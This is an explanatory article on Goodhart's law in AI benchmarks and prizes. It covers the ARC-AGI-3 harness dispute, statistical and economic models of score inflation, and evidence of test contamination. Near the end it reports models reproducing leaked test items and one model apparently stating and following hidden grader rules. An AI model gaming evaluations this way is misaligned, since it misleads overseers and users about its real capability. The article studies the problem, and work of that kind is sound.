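# Goodhart's Law in AI Prizes and Benchmarks

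## What Goodhart's law says about tests and prizes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since applied it to hospitals, universities and artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers compare their systems by scores on published tests. A test's makers want it to measure some ability, called its target capability, but developers see only a score. Once money or prestige depends on the score, developers have a reason to try to raise it directly, and the score can then rise faster than the ability, or without the ability improving.

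OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 set off an argument of this kind. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, beside 7.8% for the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model takes the test through a harness, which is software that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses memory features OpenAI designed for its own models. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, as the technology site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

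Readers drew different conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" and bring the test closer to real use. It had made the same case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where two memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. ARC Prize saw a "step-function change" in capability but declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, spoke of "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves, after OpenAI revised several of its published figures on launch day. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI replied that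 scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% under the same conditions is hard to attribute to the harness, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it would carry over to a different test of the same ability.

### Three versions of the law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target the amount of money in the economy. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 explained some of this, but Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measure each country had targeted. At a conference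 in Sydney he stated this as a law: an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In a short entry, *Goodhart’s law*, which a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, he tells this story and calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

A teaching note from Lancaster University illustrates the remark with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales and births have always moved together, and a government that wants fewer births restricts ring sales. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales stop predicting births. The correlation fails because the government tries to use it to control births, even though nobody cheats.

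Goodhart's entry gives two reasons why a statistical regularity breaks down when it is used as a target. First, the people whose behaviour the target governs gain by meeting it, so they change what they do. This reason overlaps with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that a change of policy changes the behaviour on which economists based their predictions. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also want to show success, and may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation when they notice it. The organisers of an AI test can face a similar temptation, because a dramatic score also brings attention to their test.

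The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion through his work on social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In Goodhart's example, the money supply stops predicting inflation, and the harm is a failed forecast. Campbell goes further by claiming that the activity itself gets worse. *The biggest mistake in AI research*, an essay by Hackett that criticises AI testing, gives the example of hospitals that are rewarded for shorter stays and send patients home before they are ready. Care gets worse even if the figures for length of stay are accurate.

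The most commonly quoted wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about audit in British universities, which by her account examined the institution's provision for students' education more than the education itself. Her sentence mentions neither statistics nor central banks, and it can be applied to almost anything.

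It is also the least cautious of the three. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, whereas in Strathern's wording the measure simply stops being good. Taken literally, that would make every AI test worthless as soon as anyone tried to do well on it. Research on machine learning suggests that the effect depends on the circumstances. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes efforts to distinguish cases where optimising a stand-in measure serves the real goal from those where it does harm. Goodhart himself has helped to quantify the effect. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a prediction model that is fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their own data, at a cost, to change the prediction. The size of the resulting bias depends on that cost. If the cost grows with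 the square of the alteration, the bias is proportional to the sum of the squares of the model's slopes (the weights it puts on each piece of data), so doubling a weight quadruples its contribution to the bias.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and prize contests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of 2,294 software problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a system solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own tests. A leaderboard is a public ranking by score. It does not need a fixed set of tasks. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type in a request and rank answers from two unnamed models. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, discuss both and state the condition on which all such scores depend: a benchmark is valid only as long as performance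 on it correlates with the capability it is meant to detect. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, but the condition does not depend on that view.

A prize contest pays for a score or an achievement under published rules. The ARC Prize contest of 2025 offered $1,000,000, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that presents that year's test, lists $700,000 of it as a grand prize for reaching 85% on hidden tasks. A leaderboard already confers prestige, but prize money also makes work on one test pay better than equally good work elsewhere, and a deadline favours methods that a small team can finish in months. The publicity brings in people who had never heard of the test and gives a high score some value to companies that have no chance of winning the money. A threshold such as 85% turns one number into the goal; Hackett argues that when a benchmark requires a specific level of skill,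 engineers build primarily to that level. Eligibility rules, which set who may win and what a system may use, affect the kind of system that people enter.

Organisers usually want to steer research in this way. *ARC-AGI-2* says the contest is meant to inspire work on new ideas that entrants then share openly. But Hackett also quotes the foundation describing its benchmarks as a "clear and objective measure of progress towards AGI". Goodhart's law puts these two purposes in tension, because steering people by a score puts pressure on that score. The contest may still be worth holding, since a prize might draw out a method worth far more than an undamaged measure. However, a winning score calls for more caution than the same score on a test nobody was aiming at.

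Organisers protect the score in part by hiding questions, since a system that has seen them may only be remembering the answers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* distinguishes three kinds of test set:

- The public set is open to anyone, for research and practice.
- The private set stays with a small number of trusted parties, and the foundation uses it to rank entries in the prize contest.
- The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, and the companies that run those models receive the tasks during the test.

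The semi-private set exists because many frontier models (the most capable general models at a given date) are available only as online services. To test one, the foundation has to send its tasks to the company's computers. It requires the company to agree to keep none of the data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. The first version of the test had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private tasks. The foundation added 100 semi-private tasks in mid-2024.

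### What an ARC-AGI puzzle is

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in a 2019 paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells and use at most ten colours. In an example that Hackett describes, the solver copies all the pink squares and adds a yellow square wherever it would turn an L-shape into a two-by-two block. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what *ARC-AGI-2* calls core knowledge: that objects persist, that things have goals, how to count, and basic geometry.

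Chollet wanted to avoid a mistake AI researchers had made with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Engineers later built machines that beat every human player but could do nothing else. People play chess with general abilities, because evolution did not prepare them for the game, but a programmer who knows the task is chess can take shortcuts. Skill at a known task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under this definition, if two systems are equally skilled, the one that needed fewer resources to reach that level is more intelligent.

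That kind of efficiency is hard to compare across very different systems, and the 2024 and 2025 contests ranked entries on accuracy alone. Chollet relied on the novelty of the puzzles to compensate. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the hidden puzzles are meant to be new to both the system and its builders. If nobody could prepare for them, a high score should require learning on the spot.

Hackett doubts that any contest can meet this condition. Developers need to know roughly what the tasks look like to build a system, but that knowledge also lets them guess at the hidden tasks and generate thousands of practice examples. A test that revealed nothing about its tasks would be robust, but no one could reasonably build a system for it. This seems right as an objection to relying on novelty alone. However, a test that developers can only partly guess may still separate better systems from worse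 ones.

The second version, from 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder to find by brute force, because the first version had been vulnerable to it. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, entrants to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with programs that searched through large numbers of candidate rules. Puzzles in the second version combine several rules or make one rule depend on context. For example, the solver might have to stack shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. Test-takers needed 2.7 minutes on average, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. Hackett complains that the designers made familiar types of task more complex when they should have added types that nobody knew about.

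ARC-AGI-3, the version in the Astra dispute, instead consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that needs many more actions than that gets less credit, even if it finishes. Because a game unfolds over many moves, what a system remembers from one move to the next matters more than it does for a single grid. This is why the choice of harness could make such a difference to Astra's result. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and so lack the open-endedness of the real world.

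Arguments about results like Astra's tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is how a score can diverge from ability. Part of the answer is statistical and requires no bad faith. The second is why scores so often jump soon after someone announces a prize. New methods could cause the jump, but so could more entrants or closer tuning to the test. The third is what the rules allow. What the same puzzles measure depends on whether a system must run offline on a small budget or its makers may spend as much as they like.

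## Why choosing by score makes the score less informative

A score can become a worse measure of ability even if every entrant is honest and the questions stay secret. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that cause this. They imagine a regulator who has a goal, sees only a stand-in measure of it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. In AI testing, the regulator could be a contest organiser, a customer picking a model from a leaderboard, or a developer deciding which version of its model to release.

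### Four mechanisms

The regressional effect appears whenever a measure is inexact, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the four effects. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, the top scorers tend to have both a high goal value and a lucky error. The winner of a contest is therefore probably both good and lucky, and will tend to do somewhat worse on a second set of equally hard questions. The effect is mild, because entries above a high threshold are still better on average than the rest, although their scores tend to overstate how good they are.

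Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held over the usual range fails at extreme values. People may have fitted too simple a relationship to the cases they had seen, such as a straight line when the true relationship is a curve. Or conditions may change beyond some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. On a benchmark of grid puzzles, ordinary systems that solve more puzzles may also reason better elsewhere. But that pattern is a poor guide to programs like those in the 2020 ARC contest, which solved far more puzzles than usual by brute-force search.

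In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on programs trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives an example closer to AI leaderboards. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Length then predicts quality, but training a model to write longer answers does not make them better. If voters on Chatbot Arena take length as a sign of quality, the model still rises in the ranking.

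Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a less obvious causal case. A teacher drills students in test-taking technique before they take two tests whose results usually agree. Scores rise on both tests, but the remaining differences between students come from things other than technique, so the two tests agree less. An AI developer who trains a model to handle multiple-choice formats could weaken the agreement between multiple-choice benchmarks in the same way.

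In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims knows which measure the regulator will use. The standard example is a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In a prize contest, an entrant might generate thousands of practice puzzles in the format of the test. An adversary can also exploit the other mechanisms, for instance by building many versions of a system and submitting the luckiest. Unlike the other mechanisms, adversarial Goodhart involves someone deliberately looking for the gap between measure and goal, and that person has reason to search longer when the reward is larger.

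These mechanisms need different remedies. A longer test averages out luck but does little to correct for practice on a known format, which raises the score on every question in that format.

### Estimating ability from a score

A simple model gives a sense of how much selection and tuning matter. It extends Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the regressional case by splitting the error into two parts:

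S = C + G + e

Here S is an entrant's score, C is its target capability, G is its test-specific gain (the part of the score that comes from work useful only on this test) and e is noise. We assume that C, G and e vary independently across entrants and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero, so a score of 3 is three units above average.

To estimate capability from a score, write C as a multiple of the score plus a remainder, C = bS + R, and choose b so that the remainder has no correlation with the score. The covariance of C and S equals Var(C), the variance of capability, because capability is independent of the other two terms. The remainder's covariance with the score is therefore Var(C) − b × Var(S), which is zero when b = Var(C) / Var(S). For normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. This gives

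E[C | S = s] = s × Var(C) / Var(S)

where the left-hand side means the expected capability of an entrant who scored s, and Var(S) = Var(C) + Var(G) + Var(e). The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in capability.

Suppose capability has a variance of 1, and test-specific gain and noise together have a variance of 0.5. Capability then accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the variance in scores, and an entrant who scores 3 has an expected capability of 2. Now suppose a prize leads some entrants to tune heavily to the test while others hardly tune at all, which raises the combined variance of gain and noise to 2. Capability's share falls to one third, and an entrant who scores 3 has an expected capability of only 1.

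| | Before the prize | After the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of capability | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of test-specific gain and noise | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected capability at a score of 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between score and capability | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Share of entrants scoring 3 or more | 0.7% | 4.2% |

High scores become almost six times as common in this example, although nobody's capability has changed.

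The calculation so far assumes that the prize only widens the spread of test-specific gains, but it may also raise their average. If the average gain is g, the estimated capability becomes (s − g) × Var(C) / Var(S), so with g = 1, a score of 3 after the prize implies a capability of only 0.67. If every entrant gains equally, the ranking stays the same, but scores from before and after the announcement become hard to compare, and the gain can push an entrant past a fixed threshold such as ARC Prize's 85%.

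Independence between capability and tuning is a doubtful assumption. A large laboratory may be good at both, while a team that cannot improve its general methods may tune all the harder. If C and G have covariance k, the estimate becomes

E[C | S = s] = s × (Var(C) + k) / (Var(C) + Var(G) + Var(e) + 2k)

Suppose that after the prize, 1.5 of the extra variance comes from tuning and 0.5 from noise. If k = 0.6, so that better teams also tune more, a score of 3 implies a capability of 1.14, and the correlation between score and capability rises from 0.58 to 0.78. The ranking is then fairly reliable, though high scores still greatly overstate capability. If k = −0.6, so that better teams tune less, a score of 3 implies a capability of 0.67, and the correlation falls to 0.30. If k is below −1, higher scores go with lower capability.

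*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" The formula above makes this correction by combining the score with prior knowledge of how much entrants differ. But it requires the variances, and an organiser seldom knows how much of the spread in scores comes from tuning. Rerunning the same systems on the same test gives an estimate of the random noise in their answers, but not of the test-specific gain, which reappears in every run.

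The assumption of bell curves also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals a goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak form of the law when the errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law, in which extreme values are much more common, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A contest would come closer to this case if tuning gained most entrants a point or two but one entrant gained forty from a flaw in the scoring, because the highest score would then mainly identify whoever found the flaw.

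### The best of many equal systems

Choosing the highest score can produce an impressive winner even when all the systems are equally good. Suppose 27 systems have the same ability and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be about 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. The figure is about 1.5 for 10 systems and about 2.5 for 100, so most of the effect comes from the first few dozen systems.

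Suppose 27 systems each have a 50% chance of solving any given question. With 100 questions, the standard deviation of each score is 5 percentage points, so the best score will typically be about 60%. With 400 questions, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and the best score is typically about 55%. In both cases, the winner's expected score on fresh questions is 50%. The estimate from the previous section gives the same result, because if Var(C) is zero, expected capability is average whatever the score.

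The arithmetic is the same whether the 27 systems belong to 27 contestants or are all versions of one company's model, as when a developer tests many private variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score. An outsider who sees only the published score cannot tell how many attempts preceded it. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, though, so 27 of them may give their developer fewer effective chances than 27 unrelated systems would.

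### How a reward redirects work

Economists have studied why people shift their effort towards whatever earns a reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

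In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants several kinds of work from one worker, who chooses how much effort to put into each. The employer can measure only some of that work, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. The worker increases effort on a task until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost in time and strain. When there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus rate is

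bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × k₁₂/k₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (k₁₁ − k₁₂²/k₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on task 1 and task 2. k₁₁ and k₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and k₁₂ describes how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other. In the denominator, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measure, so the best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisier.

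Rewarding the measured task can help or hurt the unmeasured one, depending on the sign of k₁₂. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, k₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus shrinks and can become negative as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. If work on the measured task makes the other task easier, k₁₂ is negative and a stronger bonus is worthwhile.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find cases where the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose an hour of work takes the same effort however the builder spends it. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder will then put all his effort into finishing on time, because care earns nothing extra. If a job done without care is worthless, a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who does not mind risk. This result assumes that people will do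 some work without a bonus, up to the point where they stop enjoying it, since otherwise a fixed fee would produce no care either.

An AI team faces a similar choice between general and test-specific work. Suppose it has 100 working days. Its capability equals the square root of the days it spends on general work, and its score equals its capability plus the square root of the days it spends on the test. With no reward for the score, the team spends all 100 days on general work, and its capability and score are both 10. If a prize leads it to value a point of score three times as much as a point of capability, its best plan is to spend 64 days on general work and 36 on the test, which raises its score to 14 but lowers its capability to 8.

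But prizes also bring in people and money. If the team keeps the same split but the prize pays for more days, capability returns to 10 at about 156 days, when the score is 17.5. With more days than that, the team builds a more capable system than it would have without the prize, though the score exaggerates the improvement. People can therefore accept the same model and disagree about whether the prize is a good idea, depending on whether they think it mainly redirects existing work or attracts new work.

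Developers may also try to shape the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that organisations that build or fund benchmarks influence the public account of AI progress. In its model, these organisations themselves gain more from that influence when more depends on the scores and when the benchmark's design is more open to pressure.

### Competition for rank

Leaderboards add rivalry, because one developer can move up only if another moves down. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models developers whose systems have fixed capabilities, which their rivals know but the organiser does not. Each developer can add test-specific training at a rising cost, and earns a reward that depends on its rank. A developer gains from this training whenever overtaking the next system costs less than the difference in reward between the two places.

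They find that in any Nash equilibrium of such a contest, a state in which no developer would gain by changing only its own effort, the systems are ranked in their true order and nobody tunes. But if even one developer can profitably overtake its neighbour, no equilibrium exists. Suppose the contest had settled into the true order. The lowest-ranked developer would gain nothing from tuning and would stop paying for it. The developer above it would then have nobody to hold off and would stop too, and so on up the table. Once nobody was tuning, a developer could again gain a higher place with a small investment.

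The model therefore predicts that systems will keep overtaking one another indefinitely, and that the ranking on a given day may owe more to recent tuning than to capability. The incentive to tune is strongest where scores are close together. Chen and colleagues point out that scores can be close both on an old test where the leading systems all do well and on a very hard one where they all do badly.

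They estimate how much extra training one model needs to overtake another, using five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They use model size as a proxy for capability, train each model on the benchmark's own training material, and fit a curve to its progress. According to the curves, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each are enough to change the ranking. Under a remedy called tune-before-test, the organiser first gives every model the same 3,000 steps, and changing the ranking then takes at least 384,668 more. That figure is unreliable because it extends the fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the training the experiment covered. It is still plausible that the remedy makes overtaking harder, because test-specific training brings smaller gains the more of it a model has already had.

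Tune-before-test has drawbacks. The organiser has to pay for the training, and the score mixes what a model can already do with how well it adapts during evaluation. The theory behind it also leaves out noise in the scores and uncertainty about rivals, both of which real developers face.

### Specialising without seeing the questions

Organisers often worry most about contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) that developers would still have a reason to specialise even if contamination were completely prevented. A developer who knows that a benchmark covers mathematics and programming in English can concentrate on those tasks without seeing the questions. The system really improves at them, perhaps at the expense of other languages or safety.

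The model has an evaluator, who acts in society's interest, and a developer. Society cares about many tasks, some more than others, and the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer may know tasks that the evaluator does not, because AI companies build their own private tests. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, and the developer then chooses the system it expects to score highest. Performance on a task can mean true accuracy over all questions of that kind, so memorising particular questions would not help.

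If the evaluator commits to a fixed, published, incomplete set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such set, there is some combination of missing tasks and social priorities under which the developer builds a system that is worse for society than one it could have built. The proof adds one very important task at which a system built for the published set does badly. It shows that no fixed set is safe in every circumstance, but it doesn't establish how often real benchmarks have this problem.

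The remedy they propose is to keep the evaluator's tasks private and draw one at random for scoring. The developer's best response is then to weight each task by how likely it thinks the task is to appear. Society's loss is at most

4 × B × TV

where B is the largest difference in performance that the choice of system can make on any task, and TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and society's priorities. This distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The remedy thus depends on what the developer believes. A developer will work on a task the evaluator has never thought of only if it suspects that the evaluator might test it.

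A score based on one task is noisy, so the evaluator will want to draw several. Drawing k tasks a round makes the variance of the score roughly proportional to 1/k, but it also shows the developer more of the evaluator's habits. Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds, under their assumptions, society's loss is at most 4B × kt / (kt + N), where N is the number of tasks in the world. With 400 tasks in the world and four drawn each round, this limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. They therefore add coverage correction, in which the evaluator uses incident reports from users and audits to find neglected areas and shifts its tests towards them.

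The paper tests the scheme in a simulation based on results from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with more than 13,000 questions. A statistical analysis reduces the questions to eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator knows 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 cover only four of the skills. Without correction, the loss grows over 200 rounds, and it grows faster when the evaluator reveals more tasks. With correction, the loss rises at first and then declines. Outcomes are worst when the evaluator reveals many tasks and updates rarely, which the paper describes as normal practice for many benchmarks.

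The questions and results are real, but the developer is simulated and works with a fixed budget, so improving one skill means giving up some of another. Real companies can sometimes improve many skills at once with a better method or more computing power, and specialisation would then do society less harm. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably measure developers' beliefs and that private tests are harder for the public to audit. Adding new tasks is also slow. HELM, a collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 in five years.

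### When aiming at a score does no harm

People can safely aim at a measure when the easiest way to raise the score is to raise the target capability. If a day of general work always adds at least as much to a team's score as a day of test-specific work, a team that cares only about the prize loses nothing by spending every day on general work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leads to a similar conclusion when measured and unmeasured work support each other. For example, a programming team that builds a better debugging method to score well on SWE-bench can also use it on other software.

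Whether a score meets this condition depends on what it is supposed to measure. Chess results meet it as a measure of chess skill, because it is hard to win more games without playing better, but not as a measure of general intelligence, for the reason Chollet gave.

The condition can also stop holding. Test-specific work becomes easier relative to general improvement once a field has used up its easy general improvements, or once one team publishes a trick that others can copy. A larger prize can also pay for tuning that was previously too expensive. A benchmark can therefore be a sound guide while few people care about it and become a worse one later, even if its questions, rules and difficulty stay the same. Outsiders cannot see how a team divided its time, but they can test its system for the same ability in a new way that the team had no chance to prepare for.

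## How systems are tuned to a published test

A developer can prepare a system for a published test in several ways, some much more direct than others. The training data may contain the test's own questions and answers. The developer may buy or generate new tasks that resemble the test, or train the system more broadly on the test's format and subject. The developer may also keep the test out of the training data but choose the training methods that produce the best score. Researchers agree that test questions should stay out of the training data, though the questions often get in by accident. The other practices are normal parts of building a model, and people disagree about when they make a score misleading.

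### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages and code, and many websites carry copies of public benchmarks. The taxonomy in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls training on these copies direct contamination. Derivative contamination occurs when the training data contains the material used to write the benchmark, but not the benchmark itself. Keeping a benchmark secret prevents direct contamination but not derivative contamination.

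*CoEval* (2026), a paper on ranking models for custom tasks, reports a small experiment showing how direct contamination inflates a score. The researchers trained a small model on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. It then scored 100% on those questions, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. That ranking is more plausible, although with only 100 questions the 7-point gap could be chance.

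Contamination can inflate a model's score and also teach it something. Before the training, the small model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. The training added 37.5 points on the public questions, which it memorised, and 21 on the fresh ones. Roughly 16 points of the gain on the public questions came from memory, and the rest was a real improvement at answering science questions.

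Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for long runs of words from the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, points out that this search misses paraphrased questions, and that test content can also enter the training data through other datasets derived from the benchmark. Many developers therefore search by meaning as well. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of small models, combines both kinds of search, removes the overlapping questions from each benchmark and scores the models again. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. This is some evidence that contamination did not inflate those models' scores much, but the developer ran the check, and the result depends on the search having found the overlaps.

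Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation by questioning the model. One method hides a word or an answer option and asks the model to fill it in. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with 513 benchmark questions on six models and found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. A correct guess is weak evidence, though, because a question's wording may give away the missing part. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used the same kind of probe on three leading models. The models guessed correctly much less often on newly written questions than on established benchmarks, but the paper suggests that patterns in some of the new questions may still have helped. The difference between the rates on old and new questions is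 therefore better evidence of memorisation than the rate on old questions alone.

If a model writes out an entire test question that nobody showed it, that is strong evidence that the question was in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four public base models, which have completed the first and largest stage of training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. After answering one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble",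 from the original.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

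When scores are adjusted for leaked problems, ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted score can understate a model's ability, however, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval is 3.7%, surely far below what it can do. The method can also miss exposure, since it counts only exact copies. ERNIE reproduced just 6.1% of HumanEval+, an edition of the same problems with more thorough tests, so its score there hardly changes. The results are strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained test items, but they don't show how well the model would have done without them.

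### Fresh and altered copies of a test

A fresh version of a test measures more directly how much tuning has inflated scores on the original. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They used no language models to write the problems and at first kept them private.

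A model might do worse on the new problems because they are harder, so the researchers checked whether the two sets were comparable. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

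When Zhang and colleagues tested models in the spring and summer of 2024, scores dropped by up to about 8% on the new problems. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new set. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard had large drops, which the researchers describe as evidence of Goodhart's law.

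Models more likely to generate GSM8K's own text also tended to have larger drops in score. This relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36), so memorised questions can't fully explain the drops. Practice on similar problems may explain some of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have been more careful with the training data, or strong models may learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the answers. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model more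 than 25 times its size.

More recent results are less favourable to strong models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test called MaxxBench, which takes 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Altering a task can also make it harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

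The same paper found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had picked up rules from the hidden marking scripts of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a system carries out by typing commands. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving a range for each voice. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden script checks. A model could have learned suitable ranges from music textbooks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules more often than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Prompted in the same way, it did so on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. During ordinary attempts, it did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for Kimi K3. These counts come from an automatic judge and a single attempt at each task. In an earlier audit, which this paper replicates, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict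 a hidden rule, and the model still followed the rule, which general knowledge does not easily explain.

### Lookalike tasks

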